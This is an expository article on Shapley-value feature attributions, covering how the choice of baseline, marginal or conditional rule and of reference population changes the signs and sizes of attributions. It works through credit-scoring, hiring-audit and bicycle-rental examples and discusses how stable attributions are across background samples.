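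For the earlier model f = 2·x₁ + x₁·x₂, with x = (1, 1) and r = (0, 0), Baseline Shapley attributes 2.5 to x₁ and 0.5 to x₂. With ε = 0.01, the conditional averages are 0.0201 with neither feature known, 2.01 with x₁ known, 0.03 with x₂ known and 3 with both known. The resulting attributions are about 2.48 to x₁ and 0.50 to x₂.

Sundararajan and Najmi take this to mean that any difference in properties between Baseline Shapley and Conditional Shapley on training data comes from the choice of distribution. But the population in the lemma is very artificial. It consists almost entirely of copies of r, and its features are independent. Sundararajan and Najmi prove separately that Marginal and Conditional Shapley coincide whenever features are independent, since matching on income then doesn't change the spread of debts. Real applicants' features are rarely independent, so the lemma gives no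 reason to treat the two variants as interchangeable in practice.

### Which axioms each variant satisfies

Shapley's uniqueness result is about the game v, but people usually care about the model f. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore restate the axioms as properties of f and check the variants against them. All three variants in the table also satisfy efficiency.

| Property | Baseline | Marginal | Conditional |
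|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy: a feature the model ignores gets zero | Yes | Yes | No |
| Linearity: attributions for a sum of models are the sums of the attributions for each | Yes | Yes | Can fail if the feature list changes |
| Demand monotonicity: if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature in x never lowers its attribution | Yes | Yes | No |
| Symmetry: features that the model treats alike get equal attributions if their values are equal | Yes, if equal in r too | Only if the population also treats them alike | Only if the population also treats them alike |
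| Scale invariance: changing a feature's units changes nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |

One of their examples shows the failure of demand monotonicity. Let f = 100·x + y, and let the population be (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) in equal parts, with an average output of 67.3. For the case (1, 0), y gets about +16.1. For (1, 1), where both y and the output are higher, y gets about −7.9. This happens because the only case with y = 0 also has x = 1, so a low y goes with a high output. A reader might easily conclude, wrongly, that raising y lowers the output.

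Conditional Shapley is linear when the list of features is fixed, but it can fail linearity when the list changes between models, because adding a feature that a model doesn't use can change the attributions. Sundararajan and Najmi use a population in which the case (x, y) = (5, 5) is very rare and nearly all the other cases are (1, 1) or (1, 2). They explain the rare case for the models y² and x, listing only the feature that each model uses. Conditional Shapley then attributes 22.5 to y for the first model and nothing for the second, but only 13.25 for the combined model, y² + x. If both features are listed for every model, y gets 11.25 for the first and 2 for the second, which add up to 13.25.

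Subject to some technical conditions, Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies all of these properties. This result is more useful than the original one because it concerns the model directly, but it takes r as given, so the bank still has to choose which applicant to use as the baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi acknowledge that there may be no compelling choice, and suggest averaging over random baselines in that case.

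### Should an unused feature get credit?

The men-only model never looks at lifting, yet Conditional Shapley gives it half of the credit. Researchers disagree about whether this is a defect.

Janzing and colleagues think the marginal rule is the right one in principle. They treat the model's inputs as causes of its output, and they distinguish a person's real features from the numbers entered into the model. Sex and lifting ability may be linked among applicants, but changing the number in the lifting column doesn't change the men-only model's output. They conclude that attempts to improve SHAP by estimating conditional averages more accurately make it worse.

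For someone checking a model for discrimination, an attribution can overstate or understate the role of a protected feature. Sundararajan and Najmi worry about false alarms, where the attribution suggests that a model uses a protected feature it correctly ignores. Merrick and Taly worry about the men-only model, whose bias looks half as large as it is because some of the attribution goes to lifting.

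The case for crediting features that a model doesn't use is that other features can act as proxies for them. A lender can leave race out of a model and still discriminate through postcode, as in redlining, the practice of denying services to certain neighbourhoods. Conditional Shapley fits a view, described by Kumar and colleagues, that a feature has influence if the other features carry information about it, even if the model doesn't use it.

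In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on data from a health survey of 25,535 people. The model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but did not use body mass index. When they added body mass index to the list of features, conditional Shapley still gave it credit, and gave the other features less. They suggest this could reveal a model's hidden dependence on a sensitive feature, but note that a simple check of correlations could too.

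The movers example shows the limits of such an audit. Suppose a third model recommends every good lifter of either sex. No woman in the population is a good lifter, so this model gives every applicant the same score as the men-who-lift model does. Conditional Shapley uses only the scores of real applicants, so it attributes 0.028 to sex and 0.472 to lifting in both models. Marginal Shapley attributes 0.05 to sex in the men-who-lift model and 0 in the third model.

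The conditional result shows that sex is informative about the score under either model, but not whether the company would turn away a woman who could do the job. This may matter in court because, as Datta and colleagues point out, an employer might be able to defend a test of lifting ability as a business necessity. Marginal Shapley distinguishes the two models only by scoring a hybrid input, a woman who is a good lifter. An auditor wants to test this case, though a trained model's output can be unreliable for such unfamiliar inputs.

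Conditional credit also depends on how many unused features the analyst lists. Kumar and colleagues prove that adding an exact copy of a feature changes the attributions of the others. Suppose the moving company adds a column for passing a lifting test that always agrees with the lifting column. For the men-only model, sex now comes first in a third of the orders, so its attribution falls from 0.05 to 0.033, and the two lifting columns have 0.033 each. Two-thirds of the credit now goes to features that the model ignores. This is hard to accept as an account of how the model works, but easier to accept as an account of what someone could learn about the score from each column.

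Chen and colleagues argue that the right rule depends on whether the attributions should be "true to the model" or "true to the data", and they test this with two experiments. The first used a model of loan defaults trained on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They ranked each applicant's features by attribution, then set them to their average values one at a time in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking came from the marginal rule.

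That result was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's marginal attribution is exactly how much the output changes when that feature moves to its average. The experiment also changed one number while holding the others fixed, whereas a real applicant who starts earning more may well pay off some debt. The result therefore supports using the marginal rule for questions about the bank's formula, but it is much weaker evidence about what borrowers should do.

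In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a Lasso model, which tends to select one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by Conditional Shapley recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by Marginal Shapley.

Conditional Shapley helps here because it spreads credit among correlated features. Consider the model 2a + 3b, where a and b are normally distributed with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation ρ. For a case with a = b = 1, the conditional attributions are 2 + ρ/2 for a and 3 − ρ/2 for b, so they become equal as the correlation approaches 1. This suits a biologist deciding which genes to test next, who doesn't much care which of two near-identical genes the Lasso kept. But Chen and colleagues also found that an Elastic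 Net, a model that spreads weight over correlated genes, achieved a similar effect with marginal attributions, so changing the model is sometimes the better fix.

Watson calls each rule "the right answer to a different question". In his account, the marginal rule suits questions about the model, the conditional rule suits questions about the wider system that produces the data, and his causal variant suits planning a change in the world. He applied all three to a model that imitates COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Race received more credit under the causal variant than under the marginal rule, because the causal variant also counts effects that pass through other features, such as prior offences. That extra credit depends on Watson's assumption that race, sex and age come causally before everything else in the data. He recommends the marginal rule for auditing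 what the model itself had learned.

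## Why can a new reference flip a feature's sign?

Even after an analyst chooses Marginal Shapley as the rule for absent features, the attributions and their signs depend on the reference population. For the same model and applicant, an income can raise the credit score relative to one group of people and lower it relative to another.

### When the group average crosses the applicant's value

Linear models show the simplest way for this to happen. Write the model as f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + c, where c is a constant, and compare x with a single reference case r. When feature i arrives, its value in the hybrid input changes from rᵢ to xᵢ and nothing else moves. The output therefore changes by wᵢ × (xᵢ − rᵢ), whichever features arrived earlier. Every order gives the same contribution, so this is the attribution against r. A population attribution is the average of these one-to-one attributions:

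φᵢ = the average of wᵢ × (xᵢ − rᵢ) over all r = wᵢ × (xᵢ − mᵢ)

Here mᵢ is the average of feature i in the reference population. Lundberg and Lee gave this formula for independent features, but under Marginal Shapley it also holds for correlated ones.

The weight comes from the model and xᵢ comes from the applicant, so a new population can change only mᵢ, the group's average. If the weight is positive, the attribution is positive when xᵢ is above mᵢ and negative when it is below. A negative weight reverses this. Either way, the sign flips when the new population moves mᵢ from one side of xᵢ to the other.

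An invented credit score makes this concrete:

score = income − utilisation + 5 × account age

Income is in thousands of dollars a year, utilisation is the percentage of available credit the applicant is using, and account age is in years. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 50. An applicant with an income of $60,000, a utilisation of 50% and a four-year-old account scores 60 − 50 + 20 = 30, so the lender turns them down. The table compares this applicant with four groups and lists each group's average income, utilisation and account age, in that order.

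| Reference population | Group averages | Reference prediction | Income | Utilisation | Account age | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | (50, 60, 5) | 15 | +10 | +10 | −5 | +15 |
| Approved | (83, 36, 8) | 87 | −23 | −14 | −20 | −57 |
| Denied | (28, 76, 3) | −33 | +32 | +26 | +5 | +63 |
| Just above the cutoff | (63, 43, 6) | 50 | −3 | −7 | −10 | −20 |

All three features change sign somewhere in the table. Income gets +10 against all applicants because this person earns $10,000 more than the average applicant, and −23 against approved applicants because they earn $23,000 less than the average approved one. Account age gets −5 against all applicants but +5 against denied applicants, whose accounts are on average a year younger than this person's. Utilisation has a weight of −1, so a utilisation below the group's average gives a positive attribution: −1 × (50 − 60) =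 +10.

The lender approves 40% of applicants and denies 60%, so the attributions against all applicants are a blend of those against the two groups:

- Income: 0.4 × (−23) + 0.6 × 32 = +10
- Utilisation: 0.4 × (−14) + 0.6 × 26 = +10
- Account age: 0.4 × (−20) + 0.6 × 5 = −5

Signs can therefore flip when only the proportions of approved and declined applicants change. If a share p of the population is approved, income's attribution is 32 − 55p, which turns negative at about 58%. Utilisation's is 26 − 40p, which turns negative at 65%, and account age's is 5 − 25p, which turns negative at 20%. Suppose two branches of the lender use the same score and see the same two kinds of applicant, but one attracts stronger applicants and approves 70%, while the other approves 10%. If each branch uses its own applicants as background data, this person's three attributions are all negative at the first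 branch and all positive at the second.

Small changes in the population usually matter much less. *RelShap* (2026) argues that taking reference cases from the training set rather than the full dataset has a negligible effect when the two have similar distributions. The linear formula mostly supports this. If a different sample of applicants had an average income of $51,000 instead of $50,000, the attribution of income would fall from +10 to +9. But the sign can flip when a feature's value is close to the group's average. For someone earning $50,500, the same change turns +0.5 into −0.5. This does little harm unless the lender reports only the signs, or sorts features into "helped" and "hurt" without showing how small some of the attributions are.

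### A positive sign is not advice

The credit score adds one point for every extra $1,000 of income, whichever group the applicant is compared with. An attribution of "income: +10" only means that the applicant earns more than the average applicant, who scores 15 and would also be turned down. An applicant who sees it might wrongly conclude that their income is high enough and that they should work on something else.

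*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) makes a similar point about a feature with a negative attribution in a model that predicts rejection. The feature's current value is "protective" against rejection only relative to the average output over the chosen background data. The paper argues that ordinary Shapley values are a poor guide to action because the choice of background is arbitrary and the values don't show which way to change each feature.

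A worked example in *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) separates the sign from the direction of useful change. The model is g = x₁ − x₂², lower predictions are better for the person, and the explained input is (16, 4), which has a prediction of 0. Each feature has its own term, so x₂ gets the value of its term for this person minus the average value of that term in the population:

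φ₂ = −4² − (the average of −x₂²) = (the average of x₂²) − 16

If the population's values of x₂ are spread evenly between 2 and 5, the average of x₂² is 13 and the attribution is −3. If they are spread evenly between 2 and 8, the average is 28 and the attribution is +12. In both cases, a small increase in x₂ from 4 would lower the prediction at a rate of 8 points per unit. Someone who wanted a lower prediction and slightly reduced x₂ because its attribution was positive would raise the prediction instead.

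The squared term also means that the population's average x₂ no longer determines the sign. The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance, a measure of how spread out the values are. If everyone in the population has x₂ = 3.5, the attribution is 12.25 − 16 = −3.75. If half have 1 and half have 6, the average is still 3.5, but the average square is 18.5 and the attribution is +2.5. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, also conclude that a feature's attribution depends on its variance as well as its average. An analyst who checks only that two background tables have matching averages could miss a change of sign.

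Kumar and Chandran also find that signs can disagree when the reference stays the same but the explained output changes, for example from a probability to an accept-or-reject decision. Suppose a lender looks only at income and approves anyone earning at least $35,000. The applicant earns $40,000, and the reference population is four people who earn $30,000, $30,000, $30,000 and $90,000, an average of $45,000. If the explained output is income itself, the attribution is $40,000 − $45,000 = −$5,000. If the output is the decision, with approval coded as 1 and rejection as 0, the attribution is 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, because the applicant is approved and only one of the four others is. A test of a new reference population should therefore keep the output and its scale fixed.

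### When other features reverse the effect

In the models so far, a feature's attribution depends only on the reference values of that feature. When features interact, the attribution can also depend on the reference values of other features, so a new reference can flip its sign even when the reference prediction stays the same.

An investor's profit for one day is f = x₁ · x₂, where x₁ is the number of shares held and x₂ is the change in the share price in dollars. The explained input is (1, 1), meaning the investor held one share, the price rose by $1, and the profit was $1. We compare this input with two baselines in which the investor held no shares, so the profit is 0 in both. The price rose by $1 in the first baseline and fell by $3 in the second.

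| Features taken from x | Profit with baseline (0, 1) | Profit with baseline (0, −3) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | −3 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Against the reference (0, 1), the share adds $1 in either order and the price change adds nothing, so their attributions are +$1 and $0. Against (0, −3), the order matters. If the share arrives first, the profit falls from $0 to −$3, and the better price then adds $4. If the price arrives first, it adds nothing because there are no shares yet, and the share then adds $1. Averaging the two orders gives the share (−3 + 1)/2 = −$1 and the price change (4 + 0)/2 = +$2.

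The attribution to holding the share thus goes from +1 to −1, although both baselines have the same number of shares and the same profit, and so leave the same $1 gap to explain. The difference comes from one hybrid, an investor who held the share on the day the price fell by $3. The comparison with (0, −3) involves two differences, owning a share and having a better day, and half of the orders add the share while the day is still bad. Many people would still find −1 perverse, since the investor could not have made any money without the share.

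For a baseline of (0, b), the share's attribution is (b + 1)/2, the average of the price changes in the baseline and the explained input. It is negative when b is below −1. Sarpong and Commey use the same model and explained input with baselines of (0, 0) and (1, 0), which give attributions of (½, ½) and (0, 1). Both baselines have a price change of 0, which is above −1, so credit moves from one feature to the other but no sign flips. They regard both results as valid answers to different questions. The −1 is also a valid answer to a different question, although it is harder to think of someone who would ask it.

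*VARSHAP* (2025) is more critical of attributions that depend on distant cases. In its experiment, the relationship between the features and the outcome changed for one group, C, which was far from the input being explained. Both features had positive attributions before the change, but x₂'s was negative afterwards. The pattern was similar for trained neural networks and for models that used the true relationship, which suggests that training errors didn't cause it. *VARSHAP* treats this dependence on distant cases as an inherent flaw in SHAP, because the explanation may not reflect what drives the prediction locally.

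The model's behaviour in group C also changed, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the reference population. This objection is fair if we are asking how the model behaves near the explained input. But if we are asking why this case differs from the population as a whole, the model's predictions for group C should affect the answer, because group C is part of that population.

### What a new reference cannot change

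Efficiency still fixes the sum of the attributions, so if a new population raises the reference prediction, the sum falls by the same amount, and vice versa, as Pliatsika proves. When the lender in the credit example changes the reference population from all applicants to approved ones, the reference prediction rises from 15 to 87, and the sum falls by 72, from +15 to −57. Income accounts for 33 of those 72 points, utilisation for 24 and account age for 15.

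Under Marginal Shapley, a feature that the model doesn't use also stays at zero for every reference population, as Merrick and Taly prove.

Under Conditional Shapley, a new reference can flip the sign of a feature's attribution even if the model doesn't use that feature. In the moving company's men-only model, which doesn't use lifting, the conditional attribution of lifting for a man who is a good lifter is half the difference between the share of men among good lifters and the share of men among all applicants. In the original population, this was (1 − 0.9)/2 = +0.05. If another month's applicants were 50% men, but only 30% of the good lifters were men, it would be (0.3 − 0.5)/2 = −0.10, and being a good lifter would appear to count against him.

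Some features that a model does use can't flip either. Suppose that raising a feature never lowers the output, whatever values the other features have. Each step in the Marginal Shapley calculation compares two hybrids that differ only in that feature, so a reference case with a higher value can never give the feature a positive attribution, and one with a lower value can never give it a negative one. In the credit example, someone who opened their first account today has the lowest possible account age, so account age can't count in their favour, whichever group they are compared with.

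In SHAP's *Explaining a simple OR function*, a new reference removes a feature's negative attribution. The rule returns 1 for anyone who is young or female and 0 for everyone else, and the explained input is a young boy, who gets 1. Compared with the training set, whose average output is 0.76, being young gets +0.385 and not being female gets −0.145. The example then uses only cases with an output of 0 as the background. These people are neither young nor female, so the boy matches them on sex. Not being female therefore gets 0, and being young gets the full 1. No reference population could make the attribution for not being female positive, because changing someone from female to male never raises this rule's output.

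These limits help to test Pliatsika's remark that comparing a student with an A+ cohort instead of an F cohort would invert the signs of the feature contributions. The denied applicants can stand in for the F cohort and the approved applicants for the A+ cohort. The remark is correct for the applicant in the first table, whose contributions change from +32, +26 and +5 to −23, −14 and −20. The signs flip because the applicant lies between the two groups on every feature.

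Another applicant has an income of $90,000, a utilisation of 30% and a one-year-old account, so they score 90 − 30 + 5 = 65.

| Reference population | Income | Utilisation | Account age | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denied | +62 | +46 | −10 | +98 |
| Approved | +7 | +6 | −35 | −22 |

The total changes sign, but none of the three features does. This person's income is higher, utilisation lower and account younger than both groups' averages. The remark is true of the total whenever the explained prediction lies between the two groups' average predictions, as a B student's would. In a linear model, a single feature changes sign only if the person's value for that feature lies between the two groups' averages. This check isn't enough when features interact, as in the share example.

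### One borrower, three reference populations

Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021), in *Do Not Explain Without Context*, tried different references on real credit data from a public Kaggle dataset. They trained a gradient boosting model to predict the probability of delinquency from 10 variables about a customer's finances. They then explained the prediction for one customer who had defaulted but whose predicted probability was close to the median. They calculated the attributions against all applicants, against those who had defaulted and against those who had paid.

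| Reference population | Leading variables | Attribution of revolving utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | Monthly income | Positive |
| Customers who paid | Monthly income | Positive |
| Customers who defaulted | Times 90 days late, revolving utilisation | Negative |

The sign flipped for one feature, revolving utilisation, which is the share of available credit in use. It raised the predicted risk relative to all applicants and to those who had paid, but lowered it relative to those who had defaulted. Monthly income was also no longer the most important variable when the reference was defaulters. The results for all applicants and for payers were similar, which Woźnica and colleagues attribute to the imbalance between the two classes. We would expect this from averaging, because the larger group contributes most of the one-to-one comparisons.

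The flip most likely happened because this borrower was using more of their credit than a typical payer and less than a typical defaulter, as in the linear example. But interactions in the tree-based model could also have caused it, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes. The experiment also tested only one borrower and one model, so it shows that a flip can happen in ordinary credit data, but not how often. When Merrick and Taly compared a rejected LendingClub applicant with accepted applicants instead of all applicants, several attributions grew but none changed from positive to negative.

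Woźnica and colleagues recommend the comparison with defaulters in this case. The borrower did default, so the bank would want to know why the model hadn't predicted a higher risk. That is a sensible question for the bank, though the borrower might well have a different one.

The sign change has a clearer cause in their second example, where a model predicts footballers' market value. The explained input is the goalkeeper Yuriy Lodygin, whose goalkeeping reflexes are rated 82. This rating has a large positive attribution against all players, most of whom aren't goalkeepers, and a smaller positive one against all goalkeepers. It turns negative against the most highly valued goalkeepers. Woźnica and colleagues point out that the top goalkeepers have ratings above 82, so in this example the reference values did cross Lodygin's rating.

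Woźnica and colleagues also give a linear example with invented data to show that a sign flip can happen without a complex model. The score is 5/3 × wages + 2/3 × savings. Average wages are 40 for defaulters and 60 for payers, and average savings are 25 and 75. The customer has wages of 35 and savings of 40. They report that wages have a positive attribution against the whole population and a strongly negative one against payers. The positive attribution can't be right, because the coefficient on wages is positive and 35 is below both groups' averages, and therefore below the average of any mixture of them.

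The paper's example probably has the labels for wages and savings swapped. Suppose the customer's wages are 40, and average wages are 25 for defaulters and 75 for payers. The attribution to wages is then 5/3 × (40 − 25) = +25 against defaulters and 5/3 × (40 − 75) = −58 against payers. Against the whole population, it is positive as long as defaulters make up more than 70%, which fits the paper's remark that they are a large share. With the labels corrected, the attribution to savings is negative against every group, as the paper reports. The corrected example shows that a lender can't avoid sign flips by switching to a simpler model.

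## What does averaging over the reference population hide?

An attribution close to zero can mean that a feature hardly matters to the model, or that it matters a lot but in opposite directions for different reference cases. The credit applicant from the previous section gets +32 for income against denied applicants and −23 against approved ones. If approved applicants make up 58% of the reference population, these nearly cancel and the average is about +0.1. A column that the lender's formula ignores would get 0, so it would look the same as income on a chart of average attributions.

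Ter-Minassian, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI for survival analysis*, give a more extreme example. The model is f = 1000·x₁ + x₂, the explained input is (0, 1), and both features are normally distributed in the population with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average attributions are 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. But against a single reference case r, the attribution to x₁ is −1000·r₁, which is typically several hundred, positive or negative. It is larger in magnitude than the attribution to x₂ in about 99.9% of comparisons.

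Ter-Minassian and colleagues call the zero attribution potentially misleading, and it is if the reader takes it to mean that the model doesn't use x₁. But the zero is correct as a comparison with the average prediction. This input has exactly the average value of x₁, so x₁ can't explain why the prediction for this input differs from the average.

### Hour of day in a bicycle-rental model

Merrick and Taly found the same kind of cancellation in their bicycle-rental model, which uses the hour, temperature, humidity, season and whether it is a working day. The model predicted 210 rentals for 9 p.m. on 8 May 2012, 59 more than its average prediction of 151 for the test set. The attribution assigns 47 of those 59 rentals to temperature and only 3 to the hour of day.

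Because a Marginal Shapley attribution is an average of one-to-one attributions, we can look at the separate comparisons behind the 3. In more than 60% of them, the hour has the largest attribution of the five features in absolute value. Merrick and Taly used k-means to sort the comparisons into five clusters, grouping reference cases that produce similar attributions, whereas a k-means background table groups cases with similar feature values.

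| Share of reference cases | Average prediction | Hour of day | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.9% | 309 | −86 | +14 |
| 27.6% | 28 | +140 | +32 |
| 10.5% | 375 | −247 | +58 |
| 32.5% | 131 | +31 | +38 |
| 16.5% | 128 | −57 | +107 |

The second cluster probably consists mostly of night-time hours, when few people rent bicycles, and the third of rush hours. Nine in the evening is busier than the night-time hours and quieter than rush hour, so the hour gets a large positive attribution when compared with the second cluster and a large negative one when compared with the third.

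Weighting the five hour-of-day figures by their shares gives 2.3, which matches the published 3, allowing for rounding. If we ignore the signs, the weighted average is about 95 rentals for the hour and 47 for temperature. Both are minimums, because positive and negative values can also cancel within a cluster. Temperature is still the main explanation for why this hour was busier than average, but the signed averages are misleading about how much the model's predictions depend on each feature.

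### Education in an income model

Merrick and Taly did the same with their model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. They picked a highly educated person with a surprisingly low score of about 0.06.

| Reference cases | Share | Average prediction | Education | Marital status | Capital gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.24 | −0.01 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| Cluster 1 | 10.2% | 0.67 | −0.15 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
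| Cluster 2 | 55.3% | 0.04 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Cluster 3 | 4.4% | 0.99 | −0.06 | −0.12 | −0.70 |
| Cluster 4 | 28.0% | 0.31 | +0.08 | −0.21 | 0.00 |
| Cluster 5 | 2.1% | 0.67 | −0.47 | −0.14 | +0.01 |

The clusters agree with the overall average for education:

0.102 × (−0.15) + 0.553 × 0.00 + 0.044 × (−0.06) + 0.280 × 0.08 + 0.021 × (−0.47) = −0.005

The sum rounds to −0.01. Cluster 4 contributes +0.022 and the other clusters contribute −0.028, so most of the effect of education cancels out.

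The average also hides the role of capital gains, though not through cancellation. Nearly all of the −0.03 comes from cluster 3, where the attribution is −0.70. In the other 96% of comparisons, capital gains barely matter. The attribution for marital status is never positive, so its average has the right sign, but that average is small partly because more than half of the reference cases are in cluster 2. Those cases have low scores much like this person's, so there is almost no difference to explain.

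Clusters 1 and 5 are the most useful for explaining why such a well-educated person scored so low. Their members have fairly high scores, and Merrick and Taly report that marital status, relationship and education account for most of the difference. The −0.47 for education in cluster 5 is odd for someone so well educated. Perhaps the people in that cluster have even more education, but we can't tell from the attributions alone.

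### Who is in a cluster?

That uncertainty about cluster 5 is a general weakness of the method. K-means forms the clusters using only the attributions the program has already computed. The people in a cluster needn't have anything else in common, so a clerk may have no sensible way to finish the sentence "compared with people who...". The analyst also chooses the number of clusters. Merrick and Taly say they chose five arbitrarily, having seen that more clusters give a more precise but less concise summary.

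Ter-Minassian and colleagues object that clusters can differ greatly in size, as these do, and suggest summarising the comparisons with quantiles instead, such as the attributions that cut off the lowest and highest tenths. This shows a conflict of signs without having to choose a number of clusters. Their method, median-SHAP, replaces the average output with the median at each step of the Shapley calculation. That limits the influence of a few extreme cases but doesn't prevent cancellation. In their example with 1000·x₁, the median attribution of x₁ is still 0.

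*GRANITE* (2026) divides the cases into regions that people can recognise, for instance with a decision tree that splits on feature values, and restricts the reference distribution to one region at a time. A region might be "working days before 7 a.m.", which is easy to understand and check. But positive and negative comparisons can still cancel within a region, even when its description is simple.

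### A narrow interval around a misleading average

The clusters describe real differences between comparisons. Sampling adds a separate uncertainty, because an average over 100 reference cases depends on which 100 the program drew. Merrick and Taly measure this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 × s / √N on either side of the average, where s is the standard deviation of the N one-to-one attributions. For the hour of day, the interval from 100 reference cases is −36 to 15. Its half-width is 25.5, so s is about 25.5 × √100 / 1.96, or 130 rentals.

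With the full test set, the interval shrinks to between 0.0 and 5.1, but s doesn't, because it measures how much the comparisons differ. A narrow interval around 3 is no evidence that the hour of day adds about 3 rentals in a typical comparison, and the standard deviation of 130 shows that it doesn't.

The same formula can cover the error from sampling the orders in which features are added. The analyst draws fresh orders for each reference case, so s includes the extra scatter. This works if the estimates are unbiased, meaning their errors average to zero. Merrick and Taly knew of no proof that the shortcut used by Kernel SHAP, SHAP's general-purpose program, is unbiased, but they saw no sign of bias in their experiments.

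### How much do attributions vary between samples?

*A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (Hentschel, 2026) isolates the effect of the reference sample. Hentschel trained a neural network to recognise handwritten digits in images of 8 × 8 pixels, then explained its output for 540 test images using each of 1,000 random samples of 100 training images as the reference. He kept everything else fixed, including the subsets of features that the program tried.

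The attributions differed between samples by about 10% of their typical size. The pixel rankings had an average correlation of 0.96, and two runs shared about 92% of their ten most important pixels. That is probably good enough for a picture of which pixels mattered. A lender who gives an applicant three reasons for a rejection has less room for error, because changing one reason changes a third of the explanation.

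Hwang and colleagues studied rankings of this kind on four datasets: German credit, diabetes, income and Kaggle's Give Me Some Credit data. They trained five types of model on each dataset and explained every test case five times, drawing a new sample of 100 background rows each time, which gives ten pairs of runs to compare. The following results are for the FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tables, with randomly chosen background rows.

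| Dataset | Test cases | Pairs of runs with different top-three features |
|---|---|---|
| German credit | 198 | 28% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 30% |
| Income | 9,192 | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 49% |

Even the most important feature differed in 42.9% of pairs on Give Me Some Credit, 4.4% on German credit and 5.9% on diabetes. The attributions themselves changed very little, though. Hwang and colleagues also measured the overall distance between two lists of attributions, and it almost never exceeded their benchmark for random variation. When several features have similar attributions, a small change can reorder them.

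This also helps explain why a confident prediction doesn't guarantee a stable ranking. Rankings were generally more stable for confident predictions, but the reverse was true for several models on the Give Me Some Credit dataset. Hwang and colleagues suggest that attributions in such cases may be small and close together.

The random choice of feature subsets probably explains some of the variation on German credit, which has 16 features. Even when every run used the full training set, the top three changed in roughly 9–13% of pairs for the neural networks. On diabetes, where the program could try every subset, the disagreement fell to almost zero. The program could also try every subset on Give Me Some Credit, which has only ten features, so the 49% disagreement there most likely comes from the background rows.

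Raising the number of background rows from 100 to 1,600 reduced the 49% to 19%. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) likewise found that larger samples gave more stable attributions and rankings, though it tested only one dataset and one model. It recommends using as many rows as possible, even the whole training set. Halving the noise takes four times as many rows because of the square root in the interval formula.

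Analysts can also choose the rows more carefully. *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (2024) describes random sampling as an often overlooked source of error and proposes selecting a small set of rows that closely matches the full distribution. When Hwang and colleagues tried this on Give Me Some Credit, the most important feature still differed in 32.0% of pairs, which is better than 42.9% but still high.

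### Noise or a different question?

Changing the reference population can easily make attributions stable between runs. In Hentschel's experiment, using an all-black image as the baseline gave identical attributions every time. But those attributions explained how a prediction differed from the network's output for a black image, rather than from its average output. The black image's output was about eight times as far from that average as a typical random sample's was.

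The k-means backgrounds from the opening section have the same problem, and Hwang and colleagues measured it with a decision tree trained on Give Me Some Credit. The top three features under a k-means background differed from those under the full training set in 89% of comparisons, but only 6% differed when the background was random rows.

Sometimes the analyst doesn't know which population is right. Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues (2024), in *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning*, calculate the range of attributions a feature can have across a set of plausible populations. They call this range a SHAP interval. Unlike a confidence interval, it won't shrink if the analyst draws more cases from one of the populations.

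In their example, a rule accepts any case with at most one of three features present, and the explained input has none. We can think of the features as warning signs x, y and z. The features are independent, and pₓ, p_y and p_z are the shares of the population that have each one. The attribution of z is then:

φ_z = p_z × (3pₓ + 3p_y − 4pₓp_y) / 6

Suppose half the population has x and half has y. If three-quarters have z, z's attribution is 0.25 and the other two features get 0.19 each, so the absence of z is the main reason for acceptance. If only a quarter have z, it gets 0.08 and the others get 0.15 each, so the absence of z contributes least. An analyst who knows only that the share with z is between a quarter and three-quarters can't say which feature matters most, however precisely the program computes the attributions.

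Cifuentes and colleagues found that most rankings in a real dataset also depended on the assumed population, even when they looked only at the top three features. Their method handles only independent yes-or-no features. Finding the ends of the interval is also computationally hard in general, even for decision trees.

### What to show besides the average

Hwang and colleagues illustrate one kind of report with the loan applicant from the opening section, whose top three features changed completely between two runs. The model gives this applicant a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk. Over five runs, the main features looked like this:

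| Feature | Median attribution | Range | Range of ranks | Runs in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1–4 | 3 of 5 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1–5 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1–6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3–11 | 3 of 5 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2–5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing credit lines | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2–11 | 1 of 5 |

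All six features raised the predicted risk in every run, so the lender can rely on the signs of the attributions more than on their order. The order is also unusually unstable for this applicant. For the median applicant in the dataset, three features each reached the top three in at least four of the five runs.

A table like this shows how much the averages vary between runs, but not how much the individual comparisons behind each average vary. If positive and negative comparisons cancel in every run, the table will show a small, stable attribution even when the individual attributions are large. Merrick and Taly therefore recommend plotting the one-to-one attributions, or at least reporting their variance and interquartile range (the range of the middle half of the values). An analyst can compute the one-to-one attributions by running the program once for each reference case, with that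 case as the only background row.

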